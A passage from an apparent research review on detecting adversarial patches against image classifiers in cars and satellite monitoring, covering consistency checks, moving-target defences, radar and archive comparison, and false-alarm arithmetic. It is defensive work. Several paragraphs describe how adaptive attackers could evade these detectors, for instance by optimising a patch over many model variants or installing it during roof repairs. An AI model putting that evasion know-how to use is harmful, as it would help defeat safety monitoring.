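A car with several cameras can compare their images with one another as well as over time. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on pairs of successive images from three cameras with overlapping views. The network classifies the latest images as clean or as showing one of three attacks: electromagnetic interference, digitally added ghost objects, or blur caused by sound waves.

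The network made no mistakes on 4,450 simulated test samples. It had trained on the same three kinds of attack, though on a different route, and Sahu and colleagues assume that the attackers didn't know about the detector. Zero errors on 1,780 clean samples is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%, or about 120 an hour in a system that checks 20 images a second.

A check can also compare different tasks on a single image, so it doesn't need an earlier image without the patch. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares the output of a model that draws boxes around objects with that of a model that traces their outlines. Two detections match if they overlap enough and have the same label. The consistency score is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of detections from both models.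 If the models detect ten and eight objects and six match, the score is 12/18, or 0.67. If an attack makes the first model detect 40 objects and only three match, the score falls to 6/48, or 0.13.

For attacks optimised against only one model in a pair, the AUC was above 85% in all 30 pairs tested and reached 99.9%. Chen and colleagues also report that the check detected a physical patch that hid traffic signs. An attacker who optimises against both models would try to make them report the same false objects, which is a harder test of the method.

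### Changing the model between observations

An operator can also keep the image the same and vary the model. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) addresses the risk that an attacker can buy a product, extract its model and take as long as necessary to design an attack. In this defence, each device makes its own variations of the factory model by randomly changing the weights and retraining until the model is accurate again. Making 20 variations of a traffic-sign classifier took about 45 minutes on a small computer suitable for a car, so a car could do this while parked.

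All 20 models classify each image. The most common label becomes the output, and any disagreement can trigger an alarm. In preliminary tests with independently trained models, attacks designed against the original model fooled a new one only 7% of the time for traffic signs and 17% for everyday objects. The new models also tended to make different mistakes, so a wrong label rarely got the most votes. With 20 retrained variations, the vote gave the correct label for about 98% of the attacked images in both datasets.

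Song and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the method and the training data but can't obtain the retrained models. They designed their test attacks on the factory model alone. An adaptive attacker could use the same method to make many variations of the factory model and optimise a patch over all of them, as Brown and colleagues did when they trained their toaster sticker on five networks. The test attacks were also very faint. For everyday objects, Song and colleagues found that stronger perturbations transferred more often, so a bold patch would be a more serious threat.

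Comparing the outputs of different models has been tested on single images, but it could be more useful for repeated observations. When one model classifies every image of a site, its failures tend to be correlated. Using a different model for each date might reduce that correlation, and an operator could also reclassify old images with a newly trained model. If the labels on an archive of patched images change from "park" to "helipad" when the model changes, the operator has a reason to look at the site.

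### Altered files and painted ground

If a second company photographs the site in the same week, its images will show a painted roof but not changes an attacker made to the first company's files. The two companies' images will also differ in light, angle and resolution. These differences are far larger than the change of two brightness levels that was enough to mislead the change-detection models, so the operator has to compare labels instead of pixels.

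A second supplier is most useful against changes that are hard to detect in a single image. In *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, Zaveri and Maiya (2026) tested how well 20 models could recognise three kinds of manipulated satellite image. The models had the most trouble telling authentic images from those with faint pixel changes. Patches and artificially generated content were easier to recognise, at least when they resembled the training examples. A digital signature on each file would also reveal any change made after the supplier signed it, with no need to compare images.

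Neither measure helps much against a patch on the ground, because the second satellite photographs the same patch and its files are authentic. The classifier might still label the two suppliers' images differently if one satellite's pixels are large enough to blur the pattern away.

**Images taken before the patch appeared** are more useful. A large patch changes thousands of pixels in a sharp image, so even a simple comparison with an unaltered old image should show a difference. A trained change-detection model may be less reliable, since Hao, Dang and Li fooled one with a patch, though they tested its map of building changes, not an alarm for unexplained changes.

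**Radar** records how the ground reflects microwaves, which depends mainly on its shape, roughness and moisture. Ordinary paint should have little effect, so a radar classifier might still report a helipad where paint has made an optical classifier report a park. This works only if the radar classifier can tell the two apart, and an attacker could respond by adding metal objects that reflect microwaves. Indirect evidence suggests that a second kind of measurement helps. Speed data made PercepGuard harder to evade, and Du and colleagues' paint pattern rarely worked on a detector that used all 13 spectral bands. Neither experiment compared an optical image with a radar image of the same site.

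**An unannounced change of angle or time** can expose a patch designed for the usual conditions. In the close-range test by Răduţoiu and colleagues, patches designed for one camera almost never fooled all three after the display was rotated, but patches designed for all three sometimes still did. A change of angle would have little effect on a flat patch on open ground seen from orbit. A different time of day would move the shadows and might have more effect, although the Adelaide team's roof patches also worked in shade.

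### One attack among 10,000 sites

Suppose an operator monitors 10,000 sites and an attacker has put a patch on one of them. The check always detects a patch, but ordinary changes, such as a new roof or an early harvest, also trigger it at 1% of the other sites. The operator then receives about 100 false alarms and one true one. If a person needs 15 minutes to review each alarm, finding the attack takes up to about 25 hours.

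The share of alarms that are true is:

*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

Here *a* is the share of sites under attack, *d* is the chance of detecting an attack, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. With *a* = 0.01%, *d* = 100% and *f* = 1%, the result is about 1%. The AUC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. At PercepGuard's false-alarm rate of 5%, the operator would receive 500 false alarms. Song and colleagues' check would produce 400 at the setting they highlight, where a driver has to look at one clean sign in 25. Both rates come from road scenes, so a satellite check could do better or worse.

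Raising the threshold until only 0.1% of clean sites trigger the check would leave ten false alarms but let more patches through. Another option is to require a second check to agree. If the second check also had a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors were independent of the first check's, about one false alarm would remain. In practice, a new building would probably trigger both an archive comparison and a radar comparison. If half of the 100 sites triggered both, 50 false alarms would remain. Requiring agreement also reduces detections. Two independent checks that each detect 80% of attacks would both flag only 64% of them.

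An attacker who expects such a check can install the patch while the roof is under repair or the field is being harvested, when the reviewer has an ordinary explanation for the change. The reviewer may also get only one chance to notice the patch, because the operator has to accept a new roof's appearance as the reference to stop it from raising an alarm every month. Any patch the reviewer has overlooked then becomes part of the reference too.
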